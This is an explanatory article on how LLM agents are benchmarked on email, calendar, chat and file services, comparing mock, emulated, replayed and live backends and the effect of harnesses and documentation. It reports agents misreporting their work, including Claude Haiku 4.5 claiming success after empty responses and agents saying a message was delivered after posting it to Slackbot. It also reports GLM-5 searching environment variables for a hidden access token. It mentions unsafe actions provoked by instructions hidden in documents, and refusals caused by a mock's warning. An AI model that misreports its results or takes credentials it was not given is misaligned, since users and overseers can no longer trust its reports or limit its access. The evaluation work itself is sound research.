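# Testing LLM agents on email, calendars, messaging and files: mock, replayed and live backends

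## Background: what these benchmarks test and how they are built

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that carries out a task step by step, issuing commands or calls and reading the results. Since 2024, several research groups have built benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for agents that work in office software: email, calendars, team chat, shared documents and files. The tester gives the agent access to an account that already holds messages and appointments, assigns it a task such as moving a meeting or tidying an inbox, then checks what changed in the account.

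The model reaches the account only through a harness, the software that passes it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns their output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a score measures their combined performance.

An agent's commands can reach an email or calendar service by several routes. On a command line, the agent writes a line of text that names a program and its options, and gets text back. That program usually calls the service's API (application programming interface), the set of requests the service accepts from other software, such as "list this week's events" or "send this message". Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. An MCP server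 presents a service's functions to the model as a list of tools to call. On any of these routes, the backend is the system that answers the command, and it need not be the real product.

### One task from start to finish

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 44 tasks on imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, and measures unsafe actions separately from success. In one task, the agent has to rebalance an on-call rota, the list of who must respond when a system fails out of hours, and tell the team.

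Before the agent starts, the benchmark's software loads the seed state. This is the set of messages, events, files and permissions present when a task begins. In this task, it includes a schedule in a document, leave entries in the calendar and a Slack discussion about swapping shifts. Every ClawsBench task mixes the records the agent needs, called "needles", with noise, called "fillers". After loading the seed state, the software saves a snapshot of the databases.

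The agent works through a terminal and has no browser. It runs commands such as `curl`, which sends web requests, or `gws`, which works with Google's office services. It reads the schedule document, checks the calendar for people who are away during their shifts, reads the swap requests in Slack, works out a new rota and posts it to Slack. The backend responds to each command and stores the posted message, so the agent will see it if it reads the channel again.

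The final state is whatever the databases hold when the agent stops. A grader, in this case a program, compares it with the snapshot and assigns a score from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues count 0.8 or more as success. The agent's own report of its work earns no credit. Anthropic illustrates why with an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

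As of April 2026, Li, Choe and colleagues had run six models in 33 combinations of model, harness and supplied instructions, with five trials (attempts) planned for each task in each combination. No trial of the on-call task passed. The task may be at fault rather than the models, since Anthropic warns that with frontier models a zero over many trials "is most often a signal of a broken task". ClawsBench has a reference solution for each task, which suggests that this one is not plainly impossible, but a reference solution cannot show that the instruction tells the agent everything the grader checks. The failures in 11 of the 33 combinations carry little information, because there the agent received neither documentation for the services nor general working rules, and it succeeded on between 0% and 30% of the ordinary tasks. The failures in the other 22 are more informative, but they fit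 a hard task about as well as a faulty one.

### Four kinds of backend

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark of 224 tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, describe a service as a function:

f : (R, S) → (S′, O)

A service takes a request R and its current state S, and produces a new state S′ and an output O. For example, posting a rota to a channel with forty messages produces a channel with forty-one, and the output is a confirmation. The agent sees only requests and outputs, so it can't distinguish the real service from a stand-in that matches its new state and output for every request and state. Pysklo and colleagues aim to match the service only on the requests their tasks exercise. This is reasonable, but the agent chooses the requests, and if it takes an unexpected route, it may send one that the stand-in wasn't built to handle.

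The four kinds of backend differ in how they produce S′ and O.

A mock service is a program that imitates the real interface and keeps its own changeable data. It computes the new state and the output by fixed rules, so a tester can restore the same seed state and start every agent from it. ClawsBench and Agent-Diff both use mocks. Fidelity is how closely a backend's behaviour matches the real service's. A mock's fidelity depends on what its programmers noticed and copied, which they can check by comparing its responses with the real ones. The ClawsBench mocks deliberately leave out rate limits, delays and other people working in the account at the same time.

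In an emulated service, a language model writes the responses. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, *ToolEmu*, in which a model such as GPT-4 simulates the tools and sets up the starting situation. Experts don't have to code each tool or stage each risky scenario, so a tester can cover many more of them. However, no program stores the state, so the model has to keep track of earlier actions, such as a rota sent three commands ago, and it may lose track. *EnvSimBench* (2026) aims to measure whether a language model can reliably replace an executable environment.

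A replayed backend returns recorded responses. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) stores calls to real APIs with their outputs, and when an agent's call is identical to a stored one, it returns the stored output unchanged. The content is real but covers only the calls made during recording. If the recording contains a calendar query for the first week of March and the agent requests the second, no recorded response matches. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore requires an explicit rule for calls that match no recording. When a call has no exact match, *Firefly* rejects it if nothing similar is stored and otherwise gives the nearest recordings to a language model to resolve, which makes it partly an emulated service. Writes are even harder to support with a plain recording, because the recorded data doesn't change. For example, after the agent posts the rota to a channel, the recorded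 channel history still lacks the post.

A live service is the real product, reached through a real account. Fidelity is complete, but the account is hard to fill and reset. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon* (Toolathlon), tested agents on 108 tasks across 32 applications, using some live remote services and some real software run in containers (isolated packages on the tester's own machines). They calculated that a realistic Gmail inbox, with hundreds of emails from different senders, would require hundreds of Google accounts for every user of the benchmark, and a reset before each run. So they replaced Gmail with Poste.io, an open-source mail server. Poste.io is a real product but behaves differently from Gmail, and a result obtained on it falls between mock and live. Live information also changes, so the graders for some Toolathlon tasks, such as those that depend on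 NVIDIA's current shareholders, have to look up the right answer at the time of the test.

Pysklo and colleagues call the tension between closeness to real use and reproducibility a core trade-off in agent evaluation. This describes the difference between mock and live backends well, but emulated and replayed backends don't fit it as neatly. An emulated service can be both less repeatable and less accurate than a mock, while a replayed one gives exact real content for reading but handles changes poorly.

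### From WorkBench to the OpenClaw benchmarks

Mock backends came first and still dominate. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024), published in May 2024, has 690 office tasks over five simulated databases. It scores each task by the resulting data, regardless of the steps the agent took. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43%. A month later, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on customer service for a shop and an airline, with written policies to follow and a second language model playing the customer. The agent using gpt-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was only about 25%. *AppWorld* (Trivedi and colleagues, 2024), released in July 2024, has 750 tasks for agents that write code, set in mock versions of nine consumer apps.

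All three benchmarks simplified the products they imitated. Yao and colleagues deliberately started with the simplest possible databases and rules to keep the tasks consistent and easy to annotate. Li, Choe and colleagues object that AppWorld and WorkBench omit complications of real services, such as email threads, file permissions inherited from folders, and limits on who can see a chat channel.

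By 2026 the agents had moved into people's own accounts. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users install and run themselves, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and can send email, manage appointments and handle local files, as *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it. It became both a thing to test and a convenient harness for testing models. ClawsBench ran all six of its models on OpenClaw in April 2026. *Claw-Anything* (2026) followed in May with long streams of events, several devices and tasks in which the assistant has to act without a request. (*ClawBench* (2026), one letter shorter than ClawsBench, is a different benchmark, of 153 everyday tasks in a web browser.)

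*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, March 2026) has 1,150 tasks on stand-ins for a company's email, calendar, Teams, Drive, personnel and IT systems. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of them.

Meanwhile, scores on the older benchmarks have risen a lot. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on a corrected version of WorkBench in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks.

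### Three claims a score may be used for

A reader might conclude from that figure that Fable 5 can operate WorkBench's tools, that it would do the same work in a real account, or that it would do that work without harm. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before. Validity is how far a score supports the claim drawn from it, so the same score can be valid for one claim and nearly worthless for another.

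The 97.7% score almost directly supports the narrowest claim, that the agent can operate this interface, but Styles and Miller give two reasons for caution. The tasks and their answers have been public since 2024 and there is no hidden test set, so they can't cleanly separate skill from memory. The benchmark also contained errors, some of which caused agents to be marked wrong for following the instructions correctly. When Styles and Miller scored the same GPT-4 model on the old and corrected versions, its score rose from 49% to 57%.

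Claiming that the agent would do this work in a real account assumes that the account resembles the test in the ways that matter. WorkBench has an inbox of 500 emails and a calendar of 300 events. Real inboxes hold thousands of old messages and spam, so Styles and Miller call their completion figures an optimistic estimate of reliability in use. An agent that handles a team's weekly rota also needs to get it right every time. On τ-bench, success fell from 61% on a single attempt to about 25% when repeated attempts all had to succeed, so a single-attempt average may be a poor measure of this consistency, at least for a model from 2024.

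The claim that an agent would do the work without harm depends on which harms a task makes possible and whether the grader checks for them. On WorkBench, harm means a wrong action taken during a task, such as emailing the wrong person. The share of tasks with harm fell from 26% with GPT-4 to 1.9% with Fable 5, and Styles and Miller conclude that capability and safety improve together. They add that the strongest agents now fail "almost entirely in harmless ways", but their own results contradict this. Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the 690 tasks, which leaves about 16 failures, and about 13 tasks (1.9%) had harmful side effects. Harm has become rare on WorkBench because agents rarely fail, but most of Fable 5's remaining failures are harmful.

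In ClawsBench, by Li, Choe and colleagues, 24 of the 44 tasks include a constraint that a careless agent would break, for example a confidential file that must not leave the company, or an instruction hidden in a document. Running on OpenClaw with full instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate on the ordinary tasks, 63%, but acted unsafely in 23% of the safety trials. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 53% and acted unsafely in 7%, partly because it sometimes refused to act at all. These results differ from WorkBench's, probably because the two benchmarks count different things. The mistakes WorkBench counts disappear as agents get better at the job, but an agent can leak a file while competently doing what a message asked. The 23% doesn't predict how often the agent would act unsafely in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the safety tasks to provoke violations. The on-call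 task is one of the 20 that ClawsBench scores only for completion, so even if an agent finally solved it, that would show little about whether the agent can be trusted with the team's calendar.

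## Command-line access and what the agent is told about it

Benchmark designers decide how the agent reaches the services and how much to tell it about them. Both decisions affect scores, in some experiments more than the choice of model does.

### Commands, typed calls and screens

ClawsBench and Agent-Diff give the agent a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClawForge*, use a command line with a small vocabulary of its own. In one of their tasks, the agent has to put a review on the calendar:

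```
calendar add-event --title 'Berlin release review' --start 2026-03-10T09:00
```

A typed tool call for the same action would look something like this:

```
{"name": "create_event",
 "arguments": {"title": "Berlin release review", "start": "2026-03-10T09:00"}}
```

The two lines carry the same information, but the agent learns how to write each one from a different source. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) explains that with typed calls, the harness sends the model a description of every operation and its parameters. With a shell, the harness sends little more than a note that certain programs are available, and relies on what the model already knows about them.

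Typed calls mainly test whether the agent picks the right tool and fills in the right values. A shell also tests whether the agent remembers a command's syntax or thinks to read the help text when it doesn't. If the agent has only `curl`, it must write the whole web request itself and get the API's details right. For example, Google Calendar expects an event's title in a field named `summary` and rejects an event without an end time.

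A shell lets the agent combine commands. For example, it can pass a long list of calendar events through `jq`, which extracts fields from JSON, and read only the titles and start times. With a typed call, the agent usually has to read everything the tool returns.

On a graphical interface, the agent receives a screenshot or a description of the screen and responds with clicks, taps and typing. This tests whether it can navigate an app visually. In *PhoneHarness*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave phone agents all three kinds of access and told them to prefer a command or tool call wherever a reliable one existed, because tapping through screens is more fragile. However, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) notes that some effects take one click in a browser but ten API calls in a terminal, for instance because they exist only in the browser session.

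### ClawsBench with and without instructions

In ClawsBench, Li and colleagues varied two kinds of instruction separately. The first is a set of skill files that tell the agent which commands a service has and how to use them. Each service has a main file with syntax, required parameters and common patterns, plus longer reference documents that the agent can open as needed. The second is a general prompt with ten rules. Five concern safety, such as ignoring instructions found inside documents, and five concern execution, such as processing every item instead of only the first few.

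The six models ran on four harnesses: OpenClaw and the coding assistants Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). Because frontier models are expensive to run, the researchers tested only 33 of the possible combinations, in 7,224 trials.

On OpenClaw, the models succeeded on 0–8% of the ordinary tasks with neither kind of instruction and on 39–63% with both. Depending on the model and harness, 39–65% of the trials without instructions ended within three steps. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, asked to clean up an inbox, replied that it had no access to email, although the command-line tools were available. Other agents guessed at the syntax, and Li and colleagues counted over a thousand errors from invented subcommands. A few agents investigated, including GLM-5 running in Claude Code, which searched the machine's environment variables, found the Slack mock's address and access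 token, and used them to continue.

Li and colleagues conclude that the uninstructed agents lacked information rather than ability. Results from the five pairings of harness and model that ran in all four conditions support this. The table gives success rates on the 20 ordinary tasks in April 2026.

| Harness and model | Neither | Skill files only | General prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
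| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 22% | 26% | 39% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 58% | 58% | 56% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2% | 26% | 27% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 56% | 59% | 61% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either kind of instruction worked about as well as both together. Li and colleagues suggest that these models had reached a ceiling, with only the harder tasks left unsolved.

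Ten working rules could replace the documentation, probably because the general prompt contains some documentation of its own. It includes instructions to create documents with `gws docs`, send email through `gws gmail` and post to Slack with `curl`. These instructions identify the available programs, and a strong model can probably work out the rest from memory, help text and error messages.

The error counts fit this explanation. Agents averaged 2.37 malformed web requests per trial with the general prompt alone and 0.36 with skill files alone. Li and colleagues think richer prompts lead agents to attempt more ambitious requests, which may partly explain the difference. The experiment can't separate the effect of the working rules from the effect of naming the programs.

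The harness can also make up for missing instructions. Without any instructions, GPT-5.4's success rate was 1% on OpenClaw and 30% on Codex, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0% on OpenClaw and 17% on Claude Code. With both kinds of instruction, the model developer's own harness beat OpenClaw by only 1 to 6 points. Li and colleagues think the developers' harnesses have built-in tool definitions that partly replace documentation, but they analysed the source code of only OpenClaw and Gemini CLI, so this is a guess for Codex and Claude Code.

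Permissions may also affect how often an agent probes for undocumented services. GPT-5.4 did so in 80% of its uninstructed trials on Codex and in 4% on OpenClaw, which allows only six commands unless someone approves an exception.

The instructions also changed which model scored highest. On OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro led without instructions, at 8%, while Opus 4.6 scored zero. With both kinds of instructions, Opus led at 63% and Gemini reached 58%. Neither ranking is reliable, because the differences among the top five models weren't statistically significant in either condition. The improvement from instructions, however, was significant for every pairing of model and harness.

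The gains would probably be smaller on new tasks. The researchers wrote the general prompt after studying 1,200 trials on 40 of the benchmark's own 44 tasks, and they warn that the measured gains are an upper bound until someone tests the instructions on unseen tasks. Under one rule in the prompt, for example, an agent should read the schedule document, the leave calendar and the Slack discussions before acting if a task mentions all three. This closely matches the on-call task, though no agent passed that task even with the rule.

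Skill files also help with typed calls. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated MCP tools for personal apps such as Slack and Lark. They found that app-specific instructions helped, but performance was still unsatisfactory.

### How much of an API do models remember?

Agents without documentation did much better in Agent-Diff than in ClawsBench. In February 2026, DeepSeek-v3.2 passed 76% of the Agent-Diff tasks, and Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of nine models, passed 29%. The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, and "no documentation" also means something different in each. Pysklo and colleagues always told the Agent-Diff agent the service's name and address and told it to write shell commands. An agent that knows it can reach Slack at a certain address can try the requests it remembers from training. An uninstructed agent in ClawsBench first had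 to discover that there was a service to send requests to.

Pysklo and colleagues measured the effect of documentation by running all 224 tasks three times with each of three prompts. The shortest prompt had about 400 tokens (word fragments) and no documentation. The second added the specification of the service that the task needed, which brought it to between 3,200 and 10,000 tokens. The longest included the specifications of all four services and had about 22,300 tokens.

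Relevant documentation raised the average pass rate by 7.0 points. A second measure, which gives partial credit and counts complex tasks more heavily, rose by 2.4 points, too little to rule out chance. Pysklo and colleagues infer that documentation helps agents finish simpler tasks but helps less with complex ones.

Results also varied a lot between models. With the calendar documentation, Qwen3-VL's partial-credit score on calendar tasks rose by 12.3 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 11.9. Giving agents all four specifications lowered the average score on Linear, a project tracker, by 4.0 points, possibly because the irrelevant pages distracted them.

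The file-storage service Box provided a natural experiment. In July 2025, it added endpoints (addresses for particular operations) for collecting files into shared "hubs". Most of the tested models had finished training by then, so they were very unlikely to have memorised these endpoints. Of the 48 Box tasks, 13 use hubs and 35 use only older functions.

Relevant documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on the hub tasks and by 3.4 on the others. The two best models, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Devstral, gained more than 31 points each on hub tasks and nothing on the rest.

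In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to organise files into a research hub. Without documentation, it tried an older Box feature called collections, received empty responses and still reported success. With documentation, it created the hub, found the files, added them and checked the result.

Pysklo and colleagues conclude that the models already knew the older endpoints from training, so tasks on well-known APIs may measure memory more than the ability to use an unfamiliar tool. This is the most plausible reading, but 13 tasks is a small sample. Average scores without documentation were also lower on hub tasks (54.1 against 73.1), which left more room for improvement. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing on hub tasks (0.4 points), so novelty can't fully explain the results.

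A model that has memorized Gmail's API is useful to someone who wants a Gmail assistant, so a score that partly reflects memory can still suit their purpose. The same score is probably too optimistic for someone connecting an agent to a company's own booking system, where that knowledge doesn't help. Benchmarks also become less able to separate memory from the ability to use an unfamiliar API over time. Newer models' training data probably includes text about Box's hubs, so the hub tasks are turning into another test of memory.

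### When the agent already has the syntax

ClawForge and EmailBench remove much of the syntax problem, and agents still fail most of the tasks.

ClawForge gives the agent hints about the available commands at the start. The agent then issues one command per step, for up to 25 steps, and the harness passes each command to the component for email, calendar, files or another service. The agent therefore has little opportunity to combine commands, so the test mostly measures how well it chooses the next action. In May 2026, Lai and colleagues ran seven models on 362 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 45.3% and Kimi K2.5 last with 35.9%. They ran each model only once, so the smaller differences between models mean little.

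Many tasks start from a workspace where someone has already done part of the work, sometimes wrongly. In one task, a follow-up item and a calendar meeting for a New York release already exist, and the agent has to add a missing handoff file and send a recap email without changing the rest. Opus 4.6 passed 90% of tasks of this type and Kimi K2.5 passed 17%. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the agent checks what exists before acting. Agents that didn't check tended to create the item and the meeting again. Replacing an outdated item was even harder, and no model passed more than 17% of those tasks. Agents typically removed the old item or created the new one, but not both.

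In the tasks whose checks Lai and colleagues describe, one of ClawForge's scoring rules requires the agent's final command to finish without an error. The rule is meant to catch agents whose last required change failed, but it would also seem to fail an agent that did all the work and then mistyped the command for an unnecessary check.

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal et al., 2026) used typed calls instead. It gave agents 206 tasks and 46 tools for messages, calendar, contacts and related functions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of eight configurations, passed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its 1,170 calls went through without an API failure. A valid call can still retrieve the wrong messages or complete only part of a request.

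Not all of that gap reflects the agents' abilities. Singh and colleagues later found that 54 of the tasks appeared to need a tool or a user account that the agents didn't have. Yet every model did better on these 54 than on the others, and Sonnet passed 48.1% of them against 28.3% of the rest. The 54 are more often graded by a language model alone, so lenient grading may partly explain this. The mailbox also didn't fully update after an agent changed something, which could mislead an agent that checked its own work.

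Two further models, Phi-4 and Mistral Large, never called a tool and scored 0%. These scores show that the models didn't work with this harness and these tools, but they don't measure how well the models handle email. Singh and colleagues sensibly left both out of the comparison.

### The same tasks through a command line and through MCP

EmailBench and ClawForge have different tasks, so their scores can't show which interface is better. Three studies from 2026 gave agents the same tasks through both a command line and MCP, but none used a personal inbox or calendar.

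*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* compared terminal, MCP and browser agents on the same business tasks. On ServiceNow, a platform for companies' internal IT and staff requests, the terminal agents did best with all four models tested. The comparison covers only existing MCP servers, which had between 7 and 83 tools each. An agent with seven tools may be unable to do something that an agent with the whole API can, because of the missing tools rather than the format of the calls.

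Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, removed this problem by generating both interfaces from one list of actions and running the chosen actions through the same program. They tested six models on household chores in a text game, online shopping and science experiments. Large differences remained, but neither interface was consistently better. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with MCP on the household tasks, but 59.5 and 64.4 on shopping. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores, the highest in most of the tests, never differed by more than 4 points between the interfaces. This may mean that format matters less for stronger models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, also among the better ones, scored about 10 points higher with MCP on the household tasks. The command line in this experiment accepted only the listed actions. Agents couldn't combine commands or filter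 output, which are the main advantages of a real shell, so the study measures only the effect of format and wording.

Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues used a real shell. Their single task had six steps on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. The steps included creating a branch, applying a patch and opening a request to merge it. Agents used either GitHub's own command-line program or its MCP server, and the researchers checked the repository afterwards. Across the five harnesses that support both, 3 of 19 trials failed with each interface, and in repeat trials, 25 of 29 succeeded with each. There were too few trials to rule out a moderate difference between the interfaces, but the results show no sign of a large one.

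The harness had a clearer effect on token use. The median successful trial used 14,660 input tokens in pi, a minimal harness, and 288,808 in qwen-code on the same task. Part of the difference between harnesses comes from what they send the model. GitHub's MCP server has 44 tools, and four of the five harnesses sent all 44 descriptions with every request. The fifth, Hermes, sent seven, including one for a tool that looks up the others. Two harnesses that both use MCP can therefore give the model very different interfaces.

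Alier Forment and colleagues also found that agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use. In the MCP trials, the researchers withheld the command-line program's login details so that any attempt to switch to it failed visibly.

One of the researchers' own mistakes was a configuration file that gave an MCP server the name of its access token instead of the token itself, so GitHub refused every call. They caught it only by luck, because the logs showed what looked like an ordinary partial failure and only the agent's closing message mentioned the cause. After they fixed it and repeated the trials, the share of MCP spending that went to failed work dropped from over 40% to 12.9%.

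### What to hold fixed when comparing models

Two models' scores can be compared fairly only if both models had the same tasks, harness version, available operations, permissions and instructions. The instructions include everything that reaches the model, such as skill files, general prompts and the tool descriptions that the harness adds automatically. Since documentation can help one model and hurt another, a ranking is more convincing if it holds both with and without the documentation. Testers should also check the logs to confirm that the agents used the interface they were given and that its credentials worked.

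Step and time limits need the same care. EmailBench stops an agent after 15 rounds, ClawForge after 25 steps and Agent-Diff after 40 turns or eight minutes. ClawsBench allowed most models 15 minutes per task and Flash-Lite between 5 and 10. The shorter limit hardly affected Flash-Lite, which ran out of time in about 1% of its fully instructed trials on OpenClaw. In the same setup, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of time in 30% of its trials and GPT-5.4 in none, so their scores of 58% and 53% partly reflect speed. With a longer limit, Pro's lead might have been larger.

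Testing every model in the same harness may understate how well some of them work in practice, because people often use a model in its developer's own harness and it may work better there. Someone choosing between products should compare each model in the harness they would use. In ClawsBench, with both kinds of instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 on Claude Code succeeded on 64% of the ordinary tasks and GPT-5.4 on Codex on 59%. There were only 20 such tasks, so the uncertainty on each figure, about 20 points either way, is too large to tell which product is better.

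## Mock services: building a stand-in and checking it against the real one

To build a mock service, programmers have to copy the real product's records, the requests it accepts, its permission rules, and the errors it returns. They store the records in a database that every write updates.

### The parts of a mock

The data model lists the record types and how they connect. In ClawsBench's Gmail mock, for example, messages belong to threads and carry labels. ClawsBench keeps each service's records in SQLite, a database that stores everything in one file. For Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues took the record types, such as Slack's users, channels and messages, from the products' published API specifications.

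Each endpoint then needs code that reads or changes these records. Pysklo and colleagues reduce every change to three operations on the state S, where e is a record and e′ is its new version:

insert: S → S ∪ {e}

update: S → (S \ {e}) ∪ {e′}

delete: S → S \ {e}

Moving a meeting to Wednesday is an update, which replaces the old record in the state with one that has the same identifier and a new date. One request can also trigger several operations. For example, deleting a folder usually removes the files in it too.

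When an agent posts to a Slack channel, the mock first finds the endpoint that matches the request and checks the required fields. It then looks up the channel and checks that the user may post there. If these checks pass, it inserts a message record and returns a confirmation. If the channel doesn't exist, it returns Slack's error code, `channel_not_found`.

Agents act on these codes, sometimes badly. In ClawsBench, Li, Choe and colleagues saw GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 respond to `channel_not_found` by posting the message to Slackbot, Slack's built-in automated account, and then reporting that the intended person had received it. A mock that created the missing channel instead of returning the error would have hidden this mistake.

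Permission rules are easy to oversimplify. In Google Drive, a file inherits the permissions of its folder, so sharing the folder shares everything in it. If a mock stored permissions only on individual files, an agent told to restrict access to sensitive documents could check a file, find no outside readers and move on, even though in the real product anyone with access to the folder could open it. The ClawsBench mock includes inheritance for this reason.

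The agent's requests have to reach the mock instead of the real service. Agent-Diff intercepts all network traffic from the agent's container and sends it to its replica services, which hold a separate set of data for each trial.

### How close must the copy be?

No research group can copy all of Slack, so Pysklo and colleagues define how much is enough. Let f be the real service, again treated as a function of a request r and a state S, and let f̂ be the copy. The two are behaviourally equivalent over a set of requests R* if

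f(r, S) = f̂(r, S) for every r in R* and every S

R* is the set of requests that the tasks use, because Pysklo and colleagues consider equivalence over all possible requests neither achievable nor necessary. They hold that the published contract defines correct behaviour, whatever code runs behind it. Internal effects such as notifications, analytics and caching don't matter, because the agent can't see them.

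Suppose the condition holds, the service and the copy start in the same state, and the agent sends only requests from R*. The first request then produces the same output and the same new state on both, so the second request also starts from the same state, and so on to the end of the trial. The agent therefore sees the same responses from either one, and the grader finds the same final state.

A single request outside R* can leave the two services in different states, and later responses may then differ even for requests that the copy handles correctly.

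The definition is also hard to apply literally. Services generate identifiers and timestamps, which never match exactly, so a tester has to ignore them or translate between them. A tester also cannot look inside Slack's database, so the only way to check the new state is to send more requests and compare the responses.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows R* in advance, because the agent decides how to solve the task. The Agent-Diff tasks cover 108 endpoints, but agents without documentation had to find them by trying requests. Pysklo and colleagues had a language model label the errors in 3,955 runs, some with documentation and some without. It labelled 10.3% of runs (35% for Llama 4 Scout) as using a wrong endpoint, such as one that doesn't exist, and 43.3% as using wrong parameters.

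A reference solution contains no invalid requests, but the replica still has to reject them as the real service would. Otherwise, its error messages might help an agent more or less than the real ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 tried Box's collections feature instead of hubs, the replica returned a list containing only "Favorites". The agent's failure is evidence about Box only if the real product would have responded the same way.

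Pysklo and colleagues check their replicas by running automated conformance tests against the real APIs and probing unusual cases. These checks support the method better than the formal claim does, because testers can probe well beyond the requests in the reference solutions. Logging every request to a part of the API that the mock doesn't implement would also help testers separate trials in which the agent made a mistake from trials in which the mock was incomplete.

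The argument about invisible effects holds for Agent-Diff because each of its tasks uses one service. It fails when an action in one service changes data in another. On a real account, for example, a new Google Docs document also appears in Google Drive. ClawsBench runs its mocks as separate programs with no shared state, so a document created in the Docs mock would apparently be missing from the Drive mock. The Docs mock has its own file list, but that helps only if the agent looks there.

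### Testing the ClawsBench mocks against real accounts

In the conformance tests that Li, Choe and colleagues describe, a script first sends requests to real accounts and saves each request with its response as a "golden fixture". The researchers then compare the mock's responses with the saved ones at every level of nesting, checking which fields are present, what type of value each contains, how an empty list appears and what a write changed. Automated tests repeat these comparisons, and a coverage map records which endpoints have code, fixtures and tests.

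One command runs the whole process, so it is easy to repeat when a product changes. The researchers captured or refreshed all the fixtures between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of testing the agents.

| Service | Endpoints built, out of the official API | Recorded pairs | Conformance tests | Documented quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 62 of 67 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
| Calendar | 38 of 38 | 31 | 24 | 13 |
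| Docs | 3 of 3 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Drive | 41 of 57 | 42 | 89 | 9 |
| Slack | 45 of 83 | 57 | 161 | 15 |
| Total | 189 of 248 | 169 | 328 | 65 |

The mocks have 198 routes in total, including nine that the Docs mock adds for convenience. While comparing the mocks with the real APIs, the researchers noticed quirks, which are surprising behaviours of the real APIs. Docs has the most quirks despite having only three official endpoints, so an API's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to copy.

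The comparison revealed 11 recurring classes of bug. In the most common one, the mock returned a complete record after a write, while the real service returned only a few fields. An agent could confirm its change from the mock's response alone, but on the real service it would need to read the record again. A careless agent might skip that step, so the bug would make such agents look more reliable than they are.

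Another bug concerned fields with no value, which the mock returned as `null` and the real service left out. An agent might look for repeating meetings by selecting every event that has a field named `recurringEventId`:

```
jq '.items[] | select(has("recurringEventId"))'
```

This command finds the repeating meetings on the real calendar, but it selects every event on a mock that includes the field even when it is empty. If the agent then tries to cancel the repeating meetings, it will cancel everything, and the grader will fail the agent even though its command was correct.

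Some mocks also had the wrong logic for what a write changes. For example, a mock might mark an unread email as read when an agent archives it. If the agent then searched for unread messages, it would miss that one. This kind of bug is especially harmful because it affects both the mock's responses and the database that the grader inspects.

Li, Choe and colleagues fixed all 11 classes of bug before they tested any agents, so these bugs don't explain the ClawsBench scores. They do suggest which kinds of bug an unchecked mock is likely to contain.

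Two known differences remain. The Calendar mock always includes a few fields that the real API sometimes omits, but no grader depends on them. The Docs mock serves comments and permissions itself, whereas Google serves them through Drive. This could matter more, because an agent relying on prior knowledge of the real API would look for a document's comments in Drive instead of Docs.

### What the conformance tests miss

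The tests mostly compare the structure of responses, so a Gmail search that returned the wrong messages in the right format could pass. There are only 33 Gmail recordings for the 62 endpoints built, so at least 29 endpoints have no real response to compare against. The Slack mock lacks 38 official methods, and an agent that calls one of them will get an error that the real Slack wouldn't give.

A mock can also return something that no real service would. The ClawsBench mocks displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled". GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw refused to act because of this warning in 39 trials across 21 tasks, so part of its caution there was a reaction to the mock. On Codex, the same model continued despite the warning.

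The mocks are also easier to work with than real accounts because they lack rate limits, delays and concurrent access. A rate limit caps how many requests a user may send in a given period, so an agent that archives 300 emails one by one may have to wait or group its requests on a real account. On the mock, it can send them all at once. Delays use up the agent's time limit. With concurrent access, other people can change the same data while the agent is working. A colleague might edit the on-call rota after the agent reads it, and the agent might then overwrite the edit. On a mock with a single user, failing to check for such changes doesn't hurt the agent's results.

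Li, Choe and colleagues acknowledge these omissions, and add that they can't confirm that simpler mocks would have produced different scores.

### Writing a simulator from documentation or from observation

Researchers disagree about whether documentation is enough to build a mock. Pysklo and colleagues argue that everything needed to build a replica is public, including record types, response formats and error conditions. For MCP-Persona, Wang and colleagues found that documentation often omits implicit constraints and error-handling logic, so they developed Tool-Traverse, a method for learning these from live servers.

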